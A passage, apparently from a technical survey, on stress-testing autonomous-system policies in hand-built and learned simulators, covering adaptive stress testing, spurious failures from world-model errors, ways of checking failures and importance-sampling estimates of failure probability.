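With a bonus of $R_E = 0$, the uneventful rollout scores highest, and a perfect optimiser would never return the crash. With any bonus above about 1.8, the crash scores highest. Log-likelihoods add over the steps, so longer rollouts generally need a larger bonus. If a search returns only safe rollouts, the bonus may just be too small.

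### Two ways to solve it

Lee and colleagues' main solver is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of partial rollouts and mostly explores the promising branches. The collision-avoidance software they tested was a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so they could not save a state and return to it. Instead, they controlled the simulator's random number generator. The searcher's action is a seed, an integer that fixes the next random draw, and replaying the same seeds from the start leads back to the same state.

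At each point in the tree, the algorithm either tries a new seed or reuses one. It reuses the seed with the highest value of

$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}},$$

where $Q$ is the average total reward after that seed, $N$ counts the visits to this point and $n$ the times the algorithm chose this seed here. The second term favours seeds that the algorithm has rarely tried. To stop it from trying only new seeds, Lee and colleagues capped their number at $0.5\,N^{0.85}$, or about 25 after 100 visits. When a rollout leaves the tree, random seeds complete it, and its total updates the averages along the path. The algorithm also stores the best complete rollout, which often comes from one of these random completions.

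Each new seed gives a disturbance sampled from $p$, so most candidates are ordinary behaviour. This works well when a failure needs a series of mildly unusual steps, but poorly when it needs one step with a probability of one in a million, because the search will take about a million draws to propose that step.

The alternative is reinforcement learning, which trains a network to choose a disturbance from the current state. Corso and colleagues consider it better suited to long rollouts, because the network doesn't have to represent the whole sequence, and to simulators with randomness that the tester doesn't control. But it can need many rollouts, and its training can be brittle.

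### The aircraft study

Lee and colleagues applied AST to prototypes of ACAS X, which detects aircraft on a collision course and tells the pilots to climb or descend. ACAS X was then being developed to replace the existing system, TCAS. The disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres, with probabilities from a statistical model of US radar data. Simulated pilots obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. Each search began from a fixed encounter that, without intervention, was likely to end in a near mid-air collision.

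The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, using 2,000 iterations per encounter. With three aircraft, it found them in 25 of 100. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, plain Monte Carlo given the same computing time as the search found none at any budget tested.

In one group of failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's delay, so an instruction to climb sent the lower aircraft towards the other one. In some three-aircraft encounters, the system issued all three the same climb rate, because it coordinates aircraft in pairs and the messages conflicted. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

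Other failures were less useful. Some required a pilot in level flight to accelerate suddenly towards another aircraft as the two were about to pass. Lee and colleagues judged such manoeuvres even rarer than their model implied, because real pilots receive traffic alerts beforehand, which the simulator left out. The likelihood term therefore did not fully screen out unrealistic behaviour, even though the model was built from a large body of radar data.

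They also ran a differential version of AST, which drives two simulators with the same seeds and rewards a failure in one but not the other. In 2,700 encounters, it found 28 rollouts in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. With the roles reversed, it found 39. The higher count for TCAS agrees with large Monte Carlo studies in which ACAS X was safer, but 39/28 is not a ratio of risks. The search kept up to ten rollouts per encounter, so the 28 came from only 10 starting encounters and the 39 from 22.

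### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

A miss distance is not always available, and it may be a poor guide when it is. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) recorded only whether the policy failed. They wanted to train a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions, but the finished policy failed far too rarely to supply examples. They instead trained the network on data from earlier versions of the policy, saved during training, which had failed often. They gave the network inputs for how far training had progressed and how much random exploration the policy was using.

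The predictor only has to rank starts by risk, so its estimate of the absolute failure rate can be wrong. If the final policy fails a thousand times less often than an early one but on the same kinds of start, the ranking is unchanged. To search for failures, Uesato and colleagues drew a batch of starts from $p$, ran the policy on the start with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with new batches until the policy failed.

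They tested five policies in each of two simulators. The costs below are the medians:

| Task | Random testing | Guided by the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on a simulated track | 1,000 episodes | 5 episodes |
| Keeping a humanoid robot standing | 110,000 episodes | 33 episodes |

For the humanoid, the expected time to find a failure fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, or 76 minutes including the time to train the predictor. Training the policy took about 300,000 episodes. By the rule of three, random testing would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, so a tester could run as many episodes as the policy was trained on and still see none.

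The method depends on the final policy failing in ways related to how its earlier versions failed. A failure that appears only late in training would be absent from the data. A simpler alternative, rerunning every start on which the policy had failed during training, found no failures for one of the five humanoid policies.

This work is eight years old, and later methods have kept its basic idea. INDAGO, published in 2024, trains a classifier on the training log and then searches for starts that the classifier scores as risky. INDAGO-Nexus also searches for variety among the failures. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the classifier with a learned simulator trained on the same kind of log. For each candidate start, it generates several imagined episodes and averages their predicted failure scores. It then runs the highest-scoring candidates in the original simulator to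 check whether they fail.

With 50 confirmations per run, DreamTest found on average 14.5 new failures of a parking policy, 21.5 of a humanoid policy and 12.2 of a driving policy. The best competing predictors found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, though the difference for the humanoid was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues oversampled failures in training, so the scores may not match real probabilities, and they use them only to rank candidates. Their policies failed on between 1.4% and 12.8% of starts, so these results don't show how well the method works when a policy fails on one in 100,000 starts.

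They also checked whether failures from earlier in training still occur with the final policy. When they reran logged parking episodes with that policy, 71 of the roughly 118 recorded failures became successes, while 20 successes became failures. Some of these changes are due to chance, but the final policy no longer failed in most of the episodes recorded as failures. A search can also find the same failures repeatedly. On the driving task, a genetic algorithm produced 36.8 failures per run, of which 33 were exact copies of failures in the log.

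### When the simulator is learned

AST works in a learned simulator much as it does in a hand-built one, and is easier in some ways. If the simulator's state is a list of numbers, as in the ANYmal D simulator, a tester can save it and restart from it, as long as they also save the policy's memory. A neural network is also differentiable, so the tester can often calculate how a small change in each disturbance would change the score instead of finding out by trial.

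*StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to search the noise from which a video model generates its frames. A vision-language model classifies whether a described event, such as "the coffee beans spill", occurs in the video, and the method adjusts the noise to make a "yes" more probable. It approximates the gradient because calculating it exactly through every step of video generation would take too much memory. On recorded action sequences that had led to real failures of a robot arm, the search raised the share for which the generated video also showed a failure from 54% to 94%.

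A method that turned every video into a failure would have 100% recall, so Seo and colleagues also checked for false alarms. They used a simulated car whose steering randomly reverses, where they could calculate which action sequences could lead to a failure. Their method found most of these sequences and raised few false alarms. When they removed a term that keeps the noise realistic, false alarms became common.

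That term also shows why AST's likelihood reward doesn't transfer directly to video models. For Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, the log-density is a constant minus $\lVert\epsilon\rVert^2/2$, so it is highest when every entry is zero. But the driving model takes 921,600 noise values, and a random draw of that many almost always has a length close to $\sqrt{921{,}600} = 960$, so random sampling practically never produces the densest point. Seo and colleagues instead reward noise for having a typical length and lacking unusual patterns. The resulting videos are plausible by the model's standards, but the method doesn't assign them likelihoods or rank them by probability.

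*stable-worldmodel* (2026), a software platform for world-model research, warns that gradients through many predicted steps can become unstable or leave the search stuck in a local minimum. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) blocks some gradients because an optimiser can exploit small irregularities in a learned model. Searches without gradients can exploit them too, and *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) found that longer searches could end in plans that succeeded only in the model's predictions. In a search for failures, exploiting the model in this way produces spurious failures, which occur in the learned simulator but not in the reference system. *Where World Models Break* (2026) uses this effect to search for the model's own prediction failures.

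The time per rollout varies enormously. DreamTest takes about a millisecond per candidate for each model in its ensemble, whereas one run in the original simulator can take tens of seconds. Video models are the slowest, with Seo and colleagues reporting several minutes per imagined rollout. At three minutes each, the 2,000 iterations that Lee and colleagues ran on a single aircraft encounter would take more than four days.

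The likelihood $p(x \mid s)$ may also be learned, as in O'Kelly and colleagues' driver model, which had little data on rare behaviour. AST makes this problem worse because it selects the failure with the highest estimated likelihood. When the estimates have errors, it tends to select failures whose likelihood is overestimated. A tester should therefore treat the ranking as a rough guide and ask a domain expert whether the top-ranked failure could really happen, as Lee and colleagues did with the aircraft.

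### What a search result supports

A successful search proves that a failure exists in this simulator, for this policy, under these disturbances. Engineers can replay the failure, look for its cause and check whether it also occurs in the reference system. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes a test in which researchers edited hazards into the starting image for a video model. Told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot moved towards it and touched a person's hand. The researchers recreated the hazardous scenes with real props and observed the unsafe behaviour the model had predicted. One confirmed case is enough to show a flaw, however unrepresentative the search was.

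The number of failures a search finds does not give a failure rate, because the search chooses disturbances to cause failures. Lee and colleagues searched two-aircraft encounters and found near mid-air collisions in 18% of them. A later prototype of ACAS X had near mid-air collisions in about 0.017% of almost six million encounters sampled from the same statistical model, a rate a thousand times lower. A longer search would have raised the 18% figure without making the system less safe.

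If the disturbances are discrete and the tester knows $p$, a single failure shows that $\mu$ is at least the probability of the disturbance sequence that caused it. In the running example this bound is $10^{-6}$, which is exact because only one combination crashes. In a long rollout any single sequence is so improbable that the bound is useless, and for continuous disturbances the bound is zero. Lee and colleagues report densities such as $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$ for individual encounters. These densities help rank failures but are not probabilities. To estimate the failure rate, testers can use the failures to build a proposal distribution for importance sampling.

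An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret than a successful one. Lee and colleagues found no near mid-air collision in 82 of their two-aircraft encounters, and they say it is uncertain whether none was possible or the algorithm missed it. Coverage measures are meant to settle this by calculating how evenly the search has sampled the space of disturbances. One of them, dispersion, is the radius of the largest ball that contains no tested point. Dispersion is informative when there are few dimensions, but a grid with ten values for each of 50 disturbances has $10^{50}$ points, and no search will test more than a tiny fraction of them.

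Even complete coverage of a learned simulator can miss a failure, because the simulator may be unable to produce it. Seo and colleagues tried to steer a driving model towards collisions before and after training it on collision footage. Without that footage, the steered model's output matched the description of a collision less well than random samples from the model trained on it. Singh trained policies in simulators built from the ANYmal D recording, which contains no falls. Some of these simulators showed a fall in at most 0.2% of episodes, but the same policies fell every time in a physics simulator.

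## Telling policy failures from simulator errors

A failure in a learned simulator may come from the policy or from an error in the simulator. In the running example, a real crash requires all three events. Suppose the learned simulator also produces a crash when the front car brakes hard on a slippery patch while the camera works normally. The 10,000 training episodes contain that pair only about once, so training could easily fail to correct this error. The spurious crash has a probability of $0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.99$, which is 99 times that of the real one. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, so it would return the spurious crash.

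### Why searches collect simulator errors

A search keeps the rollout with the lowest score, and that score is the true value plus the simulator's error. The search therefore favors rollouts with large errors that lower their scores. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the size of this effect for $N$ candidates with the same true value. If their errors are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the selected candidate's score is too low by $\sigma m_N$ on average, where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws.

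Suppose 1,000 variants of a trip all truly end with a gap of 3 metres, and the simulator's error has a standard deviation of 1 metre. Since $m_{1000}$ is about 3.2, the smallest predicted gap will typically be below zero, which counts as a crash. With ten variants, the smallest predicted gap would be about 1.5 metres. A longer search therefore finds more extreme simulator errors as well as more real failures.

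Averaging over random seeds reduces noise in the estimate but not systematic error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a straight-line model fitted to randomised data is accurate on average, yet the option it ranks highest has a true outcome of zero. Testing on held-out data doesn't reveal the problem, because those data are spread over all the options and the optimiser picks one at the edge. Similarly, a simulator's average accuracy on recorded driving is weak evidence of its accuracy in the unusual conditions that a search reaches.

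### Policies trained in the same simulator

Policies can also learn to exploit simulator errors during training, which can hide real failures. If a simulator overestimates the grip on slippery patches, a policy trained in it can learn to brake too late. A test in the same simulator then shows a safe stop, so the tester sees no failure to investigate.

According to *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), the problem arises because developers usually fit a simulator for average accuracy over the states in the data, whereas a policy trained in the simulator depends on the worst error it can exploit. Singh found this problem in the ANYmal D simulators, where the failed policies' simulated states and commands lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the original developers' policy. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent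 World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) describe a planner that exploited a model's tendency to predict that a cube would attach to the gripper after a missed grasp.

Optimizing against a learned simulator does not always exploit its errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a two-link pendulum swing-up task, and suggests that short prediction horizons and replanning at every step keep them small. Neither helps much in a test run entirely in the simulator, where rollouts may be long and no real observations correct the predictions.

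In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reduced the problem by updating the simulator as the policy changed. They trained it on 1,500 robot-arm episodes from the original policy, improved the policy in it, and then added 1,000 episodes from the improved policy. They also started some simulated rollouts close to states where the policy had failed, so prediction errors had less time to accumulate. In one example, a rollout from the beginning of the task falsely showed success, while one that started near the critical moment correctly showed the failure. A tester can re-examine a suspicious success by starting another rollout near the critical moment.

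Even without such training, a simulator may hide failures. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) finds that robot world models predict success for actions that should fail. In *GroundedDream* (2026), two world models overestimated success most for the weaker policies, which made good and bad policies look more alike. It is safest to test a policy in a simulator that was not used to train it and whose own training data includes runs of the finished policy.

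### Searching for the simulator's own errors

BasinLens, the method in *Where World Models Break*, searches directly for simulator errors, regardless of whether the policy succeeds. It looks for valid starting conditions or action sequences for which the world model's prediction ends far from what happens in the reference system.

The main test uses Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block towards a goal. Each input sets the horizontal and vertical positions of the pusher, the block and the goal, and each coordinate has five possible values. Of the $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations, 12,016 keep the objects far enough apart to be valid. For each input, BasinLens runs the task in the physics simulator with eight random seeds and compares the world model's last predicted state with the true one. The score is the average of the four largest squared errors.

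After every trial, BasinLens uses Bayesian optimisation to propose inputs from anywhere on the grid. It also proposes inputs that differ in one coordinate from one of the four worst found so far. It then ranks all the proposals together and tries the top one. The comparison below, with random search and with ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which lacks the one-coordinate changes, gives the share of 64 runs that found an input scoring at least 1.60.

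| Inputs tried per run | BasinLens | Bayesian optimisation | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.2% | 9.4% | 1.6% |
| 32 | 20.3% | 23.4% | 4.7% |
| 64 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 10.9% |

With 64 tries, the two guided methods, BasinLens and Bayesian optimisation, both clearly beat random search. BasinLens succeeded in 35 runs and Bayesian optimisation in 26, but this difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.061$), and BasinLens did slightly worse with fewer tries. Its average best score at 64 tries was significantly higher, but the difference was small (1.572 against 1.547). In four studies on Atari games, random search or Bayesian optimisation did best.

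Because a search selects inputs for their extreme scores, those inputs need to be measured again. *Where World Models Break* reports new measurements for two smaller grids, but not for the one with 12,016 inputs. On a grid of 576, the 24 inputs selected by BasinLens averaged 1.311 on 16 new seeds, compared with 1.292 for inputs selected by random search and 1.186 for the task's default start, so BasinLens's advantage over random search was small. On a grid of 3,510, the evaluation also covered every valid input one step away from the eight worst ones. These neighbourhoods averaged 1.252, compared with 0.608 around inputs with middling scores and 0.546 around random ones. The difference was smaller on an earlier set of seeds, where the neighbourhoods of the worst inputs averaged 0.997 and both controls averaged about 0.65.

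These results concern the world model's prediction errors and don't measure how often they occur in use. Random search's success rate suggests that roughly 20 of the 12,016 inputs exceed the threshold, but those inputs are evenly spaced on a grid, and real episodes may start from some of them more often than others. If real episodes often start from one of those 20, the error is common in use.

A large prediction error also needn't affect the outcome of the task. In a follow-up experiment, one controller chose actions using the world model's predictions and another used the physics simulator. Relying on the world model reduced progress towards the goal by 0.44 of the block's initial distance at starts with high prediction error, and by 0.47 at starts with middling error. This is weak evidence, with only four starts in each group, but it doesn't suggest that the worst predictions cause the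 worst decisions.

Some prediction errors do change the outcome. In another task, the agent has to pass through an opening in a wall. It was tested on a library of 900 configurations chosen to favour difficult cases. In 92 of them, the agent passed through in the reference system, but the world model predicted that it would stay on the original side. A tester who relied on that model would wrongly record these as failures.

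### Checking a failure

A tester who has found a failure can rerun it on fresh seeds, try nearby conditions, look for violations of physics, run it in other simulators, and finally replay it in the reference system. This order puts the checks that take the least effort first. None of the checks before the replay can establish that a failure is real, so they are best used to decide which failures to replay.

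To rerun a failure on fresh seeds, the tester keeps the disturbances that the search chose and redraws all other randomness. If the failure disappears, it probably depended on an unlucky draw. If it recurs, the simulator may still have a systematic error, as BasinLens's results on new seeds show. In a deterministic simulator every failure recurs, so this check is uninformative. The tester should also record the share of reruns that fail rather than require all of them to fail. If the policy truly crashes 80% of the time under the tested conditions, all five of five reruns would crash only about a third of the time.

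Testing nearby conditions shows whether a failure depends on one exact setting. A failure that persists when the starting gap changes by half a metre is unlikely to be a numerical quirk. It may still be spurious, because BasinLens's prediction errors also extended over whole neighbourhoods. An isolated failure can be real. In the running example, removing any one of the three events prevents the crash, so every neighbour of the real failure is safe. The simulator may also get the neighbours wrong. *WorldFailBench* found that generated rollouts often understated how much a change in the scene affected success.

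A physical consistency check looks for impossible events, such as objects that pass through each other, jump across the scene or vanish, all of which Wang and colleagues list as errors of world models. When the simulator outputs physical quantities, much of this check is arithmetic. If the front car goes from 70 km/h to a standstill in half a second, it decelerates at about 39 m/s², or four times gravity, which normal braking can't produce. But many errors are physically possible. A car braking from 70 km/h stops in 27 metres if it decelerates at 7 m/s², and in 38 metres if it decelerates at 5 m/s². Both rates are reasonable for some road, so you need measurements to tell which is right for this one.

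Rerunning a failure in other simulators can expose errors specific to the simulator where it was found. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) tested three lane-keeping systems in three hand-built driving simulators. Each failure was rerun five times in every simulator that the search had not used, and counted as valid only if it recurred every time. When the search used one simulator, 47% of failures were valid, compared with 70% when it scored each road in two simulators at once. However, failures from the single-simulator search had to recur in two new simulators, while those from the joint search had to recur in only one. If a failure had a 69% chance of recurring in each new simulator, independently, 69% would recur in one given simulator and about 47% in both, so the additional simulator check alone may explain the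 difference.

Learned simulators are less independent than this because they often share training data. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three predictors of the same design for Push-T and measured how much their predictions differed. When the floor became slippery partway through a rollout, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its usual size, while disagreement among the predictors fell to 0.77 times its usual level. A lighting change that did not affect the physics raised disagreement by 13%, more than any physical change did.

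The reason was that the predictors made almost no use of the block's past motion. Each received the last three frames, but replacing the two older ones with copies of the current frame barely changed the prediction error, even on the slippery floor. All the training data had the same friction, so a predictor could do well without learning to infer friction from motion. Khan and Šiljak therefore doubt that a more varied ensemble would help, since predictors that ignore the evidence of a change would not disagree more when one occurs. The error measured against the next real frame did double on the slippery floor, but measuring it requires the reference system. The study covers one task and three predictors trained much less than the published model, though the published model also ignored the block's past motion.

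Even when simulators agree on a failure, it may not be real, because they can share errors. If a fifth of all spurious failures come from a gap in the training data that every simulator shares, at least that fifth will pass this check, however many simulators the tester adds. Simulators trained on different recordings help, and a hand-built one may help more because its errors have other causes. A failure that appears in only one simulator may still be real if that simulator is the only one trained on crashes.

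The decisive check is to replay the failure in the reference system. The tester recreates the disturbances and lets the policy respond to what it observes there. The tester can instead repeat the actions recorded in the simulated run. This shows whether the simulator predicted their consequences correctly, which helps locate the error, but it doesn't show what the policy would do in the reference system. If the policy fails in the replay, the failure is real, unless the reference is itself a physics simulator, whose own errors could have caused the failure.

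A safe replay is harder to interpret, because the tester may not have recreated the conditions exactly and the outcome may be partly random. By the rule of three, 30 safe replays are still consistent with a failure probability of up to about 10% under those conditions. To find failures the simulator missed, the tester also has to replay some runs that succeeded in the simulator.

Spurious failures can improve the next search. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) replays each failure found with a neural network in the original system model, excludes the spurious ones and searches again. In a continuous space, excluding single points may achieve little, since the search can return another point very close to the last one. *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (2019) describes a method that instead adds the spurious case and its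 true outcome to the training data and rebuilds the simulator. This also corrects the surrounding region, but it changes the failure probability in the simulator, so rollouts from before and after the update shouldn't go into the same estimate.

### Sorting failures in bulk

A simulator can generate far more apparent failures than anyone can replay. For driving tests, *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting rollouts into valid failures, dangerous but valid situations, safe runs, duplicates, invalid scenarios and artefacts. A collision with a driver who plausibly fails to give way is a valid failure, whereas an emergency stop caused by a broken connection in the road map is an artefact. The method also checks whether each rollout contains what the tester requested. A request for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night doesn't count as covered if the simulator produces daytime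 traffic with no pedestrians.

Their stopping rule allows testing to end when a window of recent rollouts adds almost no new valid coverage and almost no new kinds of valid failure. The uncertainty interval around the estimated failure probability must also be narrow enough, the share of artefacts must be low, and no required category may be empty. The tester sets all the thresholds.

Cui and colleagues first applied the sorting to 1,219 events from a traffic simulator. They counted 230 valid failures, 299 dangerous but valid situations and 690 artefacts, so more than half of the apparent dangers were not evidence against the policy. The pool also contained exactly 230 collisions, and the other 989 events were hard braking. These totals suggest that every collision was counted as a valid failure and every artefact was a braking event. If so, the data do not test whether the sorting can tell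 a real collision from a spurious one, which is harder.

They then compared ways of choosing 100 of these events for a test report. Coverage here combines the share of categories, and of pairs of categories, that the selection contains:

| Selection method | Coverage | Valid failures | Artefacts or invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.24 | 15 | 55 |
| Highest risk first | 0.09 | 100 | 0 |
| Widest coverage first | 0.24 | 17 | 58 |
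| WM-Cov | 0.23 | 99 | 0 |

WM-Cov combines wide coverage with many valid failures. Its lack of artefacts is less impressive, because its selection score penalises events already marked as likely artefacts. The result therefore depends on the labels, and in a blind audit of 141 rollouts, the labels matched exactly in only 41% of cases. Cohen's kappa was 0.28 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Most disagreements were about duplicates, and the audit found no errors in identifying artefacts.

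On a second pool, which Cui and colleagues built to resemble the output of a world model, testing stopped after 66 rollouts without accepting an artefact, compared with 109 rollouts when selecting by coverage alone. This demonstration used the stopping conditions on coverage, new kinds of failure and artefacts, but not the one on the failure probability. It provides little evidence about rare failures, because a kind of failure that occurs in one rollout in a thousand has only a 6% chance of appearing among 66 random ones. New kinds can therefore seem to have run out long before the rare ones appear.

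A trial with an actual video world model tested only whether rollouts ran to completion. Of 360 requested rollouts, 304 were completed and 56 were partial. The model completed 174 of the 180 rollouts requested at 5 seconds, but only 130 of the 180 requested at 7.5 seconds. A tester who counts partial rollouts as safe will underestimate the failure rate if the simulator tends to break down in difficult situations.

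An engineer using the labels for debugging needs to see a repeated failure only once, but an estimate of the failure probability must count every occurrence. Discarding artefacts also biases the estimate if the policy would have failed under the same disturbances in the reference system. Suppose 10,000 rollouts from $p$ contain 20 confirmed failures and 30 artefacts whose outcomes in the reference system are unknown. The observed failure rate is then between 0.2% and 0.5%, before allowing for sampling error and missed failures.

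## Estimating the failure probability by importance sampling

Importance sampling favours disturbances that cause failures, as a search does, but it also lets the tester estimate the failure rate. It draws the disturbances from a known proposal distribution $q$, so the tester can correct for the difference between $q$ and the nominal distribution $p$.

### The estimator and the ideal proposal

The tester draws $N$ sequences of disturbances from $q$, runs the policy on each in the simulator, and computes

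$$\hat\mu = \frac{w(\mathbf{x}_1)\,\mathbf{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}_1) \in F\} + \dots + w(\mathbf{x}_N)\,\mathbf{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}_N) \in F\}}{N}.$$

Each failure adds its importance weight, $w = p/q$, to the sum, and each safe rollout adds zero. A failure that is 1,000 times more likely under $q$ than under $p$ therefore adds 0.001.

To check that this gives the right answer on average, take the expected value of one term. It is a sum over all possible sequences, or an integral if the disturbances are continuous:

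$$\sum_{\mathbf{x}} q(\mathbf{x})\,\frac{p(\mathbf{x})}{q(\mathbf{x})}\,\mathbf{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \in F\} = \sum_{\mathbf{x}} p(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \in F\} = \mu.$$

The estimator is therefore unbiased, which means that the results would average to $\mu$ if the tester repeated the experiment many times. This holds for any $q$ that gives a positive probability to every failure possible under $p$. If $q$ can't produce some of these failures, their probability is missing from the sum and the estimate is too low on average.

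The $\mu$ in this proof is the simulator's failure probability. Since $f$ describes what happens in the simulator, $\mu$ includes spurious failures but excludes missed ones.

In a rollout of many steps, the simulator's own random transitions cancel from the weight, which leaves a product over the disturbances alone:

$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{p(x_t \mid s_t)}{q(x_t \mid s_t)}.$$

This suits learned simulators, because the tester never needs to compute their transition probabilities.

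The choice of $q$ determines the precision. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}\sim q}\left[w(\mathbf{x})^2\,\mathbf{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \in F\}\right] - \mu^2\right),$$

and one proposal reduces it to zero:

$$q^*(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{p(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \in F\}}{\mu}.$$

This is the nominal distribution restricted to failures and rescaled to sum to 1. Every rollout drawn from it fails, and every weight equals $p/q^* = \mu$, so a single rollout gives $\mu$ exactly. Writing down $q^*$ requires already knowing $\mu$ and which sequences fail, but it is still a useful target because a good proposal should produce all the failures, in the same relative proportions as under $p$. AST looks for the most likely failure, which is only the peak of $q^*$.

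### The running example

Suppose the tester raises the probability of each of the three events in the running example from 0.01 to 0.5. A crash then happens in $0.5^3 = 12.5\%$ of runs, and each crash has weight $(0.01/0.5)^3 = 8 \times 10^{-6}$. A thousand runs contain about 125 crashes, so the estimate is

$$\frac{125 \times 8 \times 10^{-6}}{1{,}000} = 10^{-6}.$$

The number of crashes has a standard deviation of about 10.5 across experiments, which gives a relative error of about 8%. Plain sampling would need about 140 million runs for the same precision.

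Raising the probabilities to 0.9 lowers the error to about 2%. If all three events are certain, every run crashes with weight $10^{-6}$, so one run is enough. This proposal is ideal only if there is no other way to crash. Suppose the learned simulator also has the spurious crash from the previous section, which needs only hard braking and a slippery patch. The simulator's failure probability is then $10^{-4}$. A proposal that makes all three events certain never produces a run with only those two events, so it still returns $10^{-6}$, with an apparent error of zero. The proposal with probabilities of 0.5 produces such a run 12.5% of the time, with weight $0.02 \times 0.02 \times 1.98 \approx 7.9 \times 10^{-4}$, and correctly returns about $10^{-4}$.

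### The cross-entropy method

Real tests have too many disturbances to set by hand. The cross-entropy method chooses a proposal from a family $q_\theta$, such as normal distributions with adjustable means, by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q^*$, which is the average of $\log(q^*/q_\theta)$ over draws from $q^*$. Only $q_\theta$ depends on $\theta$, so this means maximising the average of $\log q_\theta$ over failures drawn from $q^*$. In effect, the method fits the proposal to the failures by maximum likelihood, weighting each failure by its probability under $p$. O'Kelly and colleagues used it to make simulated drivers more dangerous.

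At the start there are usually no failures to fit. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, describe how a temporary threshold gets around this:

1. Draw a batch of rollouts from the current proposal, which starts at or near $p$.
2. Sort them by score. Set the temporary threshold so that a fixed share of the batch, say the worst 2%, counts as failures. If more than that share really fail, use the real threshold.
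3. Refit $\theta$ to the rollouts that meet the threshold, giving each its weight $p/q_\theta$.
4. Repeat with the new proposal until the real threshold applies, then estimate $\mu$.

In the running example, the score is the smallest gap, which was assumed earlier to be 12 metres with no events, 8 with one, 3 with two and 0 with all three. In a first batch of 1,000 runs from $p$, about 30 have an event, and nearly all of those have exactly one. The worst 2% of runs therefore have gaps of 8 metres or less, so the threshold is 8 metres. Each event occurs in about a third of the runs that have a gap of 8 metres or less, so the refit raises each probability from 0.01 to about 0.33. In the next batch, about 37 runs crash, which is more than 2%, so the threshold becomes 0 metres, the actual threshold for a crash. All of the crashes contain all three events, so the refit sets each probability to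 1, which gives the ideal proposal after two batches.

The weights in step 3 matter when there are several kinds of failure. If the simulator also has the spurious crash, about two thirds of the crashes in the second batch happen with a working camera. Each of these has about 50 times the weight of a crash with dropped frames, so the refit returns the probability of dropped frames to 0.01. This is correct because only one crash in a hundred involves dropped frames under $p$. An unweighted fit would have left the probability at a third.

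Corso, Kim and their co-authors include all the rollouts from the early batches in the final estimate, weighting each by the proposal that produced it. The estimate stays unbiased because the tester fixes each proposal before running its batch. Innes and Ramamoorthy instead used 1,000 rollouts to train their proposal for the braking test and 100 new ones for the estimate.

### Proposals that respond to the state

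A single distribution of disturbances is often too crude. For example, a controller that balances a pole can let it fall to the left or to the right. Disturbances meant to make it fall should push left when the pole leans left and right when it leans right, and no fixed distribution does both. Corso and colleagues therefore use a neural network that takes the current state and outputs a distribution for the next disturbance. They train it with cross-entropy steps. These resemble policy-gradient reinforcement learning, which makes actions more probable when they lead to high reward, but with a weighted failure in place of the reward.

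The ideal proposal also has a simple form at each step. Let $v(s)$ be the probability that a rollout now in state $s$ ends in failure under $p$. If the disturbance $x$ determines the next state $s'$, the ideal proposal is

$$q^*(x \mid s) = p(x \mid s)\,\frac{v(s')}{v(s)}.$$

The ideal proposal distribution multiplies each disturbance's probability by the factor by which that disturbance raises the chance of failure. If the braking in the running example comes first, it raises the failure probability $v$ from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$, so the ideal probability of hard braking is $0.01 \times 10^{-4}/10^{-6} = 1$.

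Training is difficult for long rollouts because the weights in step 3 vary so much that a few rollouts determine the fit. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) keeps a set of rollouts and repeatedly draws a candidate replacement for each one from the current proposal. The candidate replaces the old rollout with probability $\min(1, \tilde w_{\text{new}}/\tilde w_{\text{old}})$, where $\tilde w$ is the importance weight multiplied by a factor that is close to 1 for failures and falls smoothly towards 0 for safer rollouts. Over time the set comes to resemble a sample of failures under $p$, so the network can be trained on it without further weighting.

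The method was tested on four simulated systems. The disturbances were pushes on a pendulum in the first; a pedestrian's movements and a car's errors in perceiving them in the second; an intruding aircraft's climb rate in the third; and errors in the readings of an F-16's ground-avoidance system in the fourth. Each method had 50,000 rollouts per trial. The table gives the average error over ten trials as a share of the true failure probability.

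| System | Steps | Failure probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy, ignoring the state | Policy gradient | Gradually updated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | $1.96 \times 10^{-5}$ | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 100 | $5.90 \times 10^{-5}$ | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
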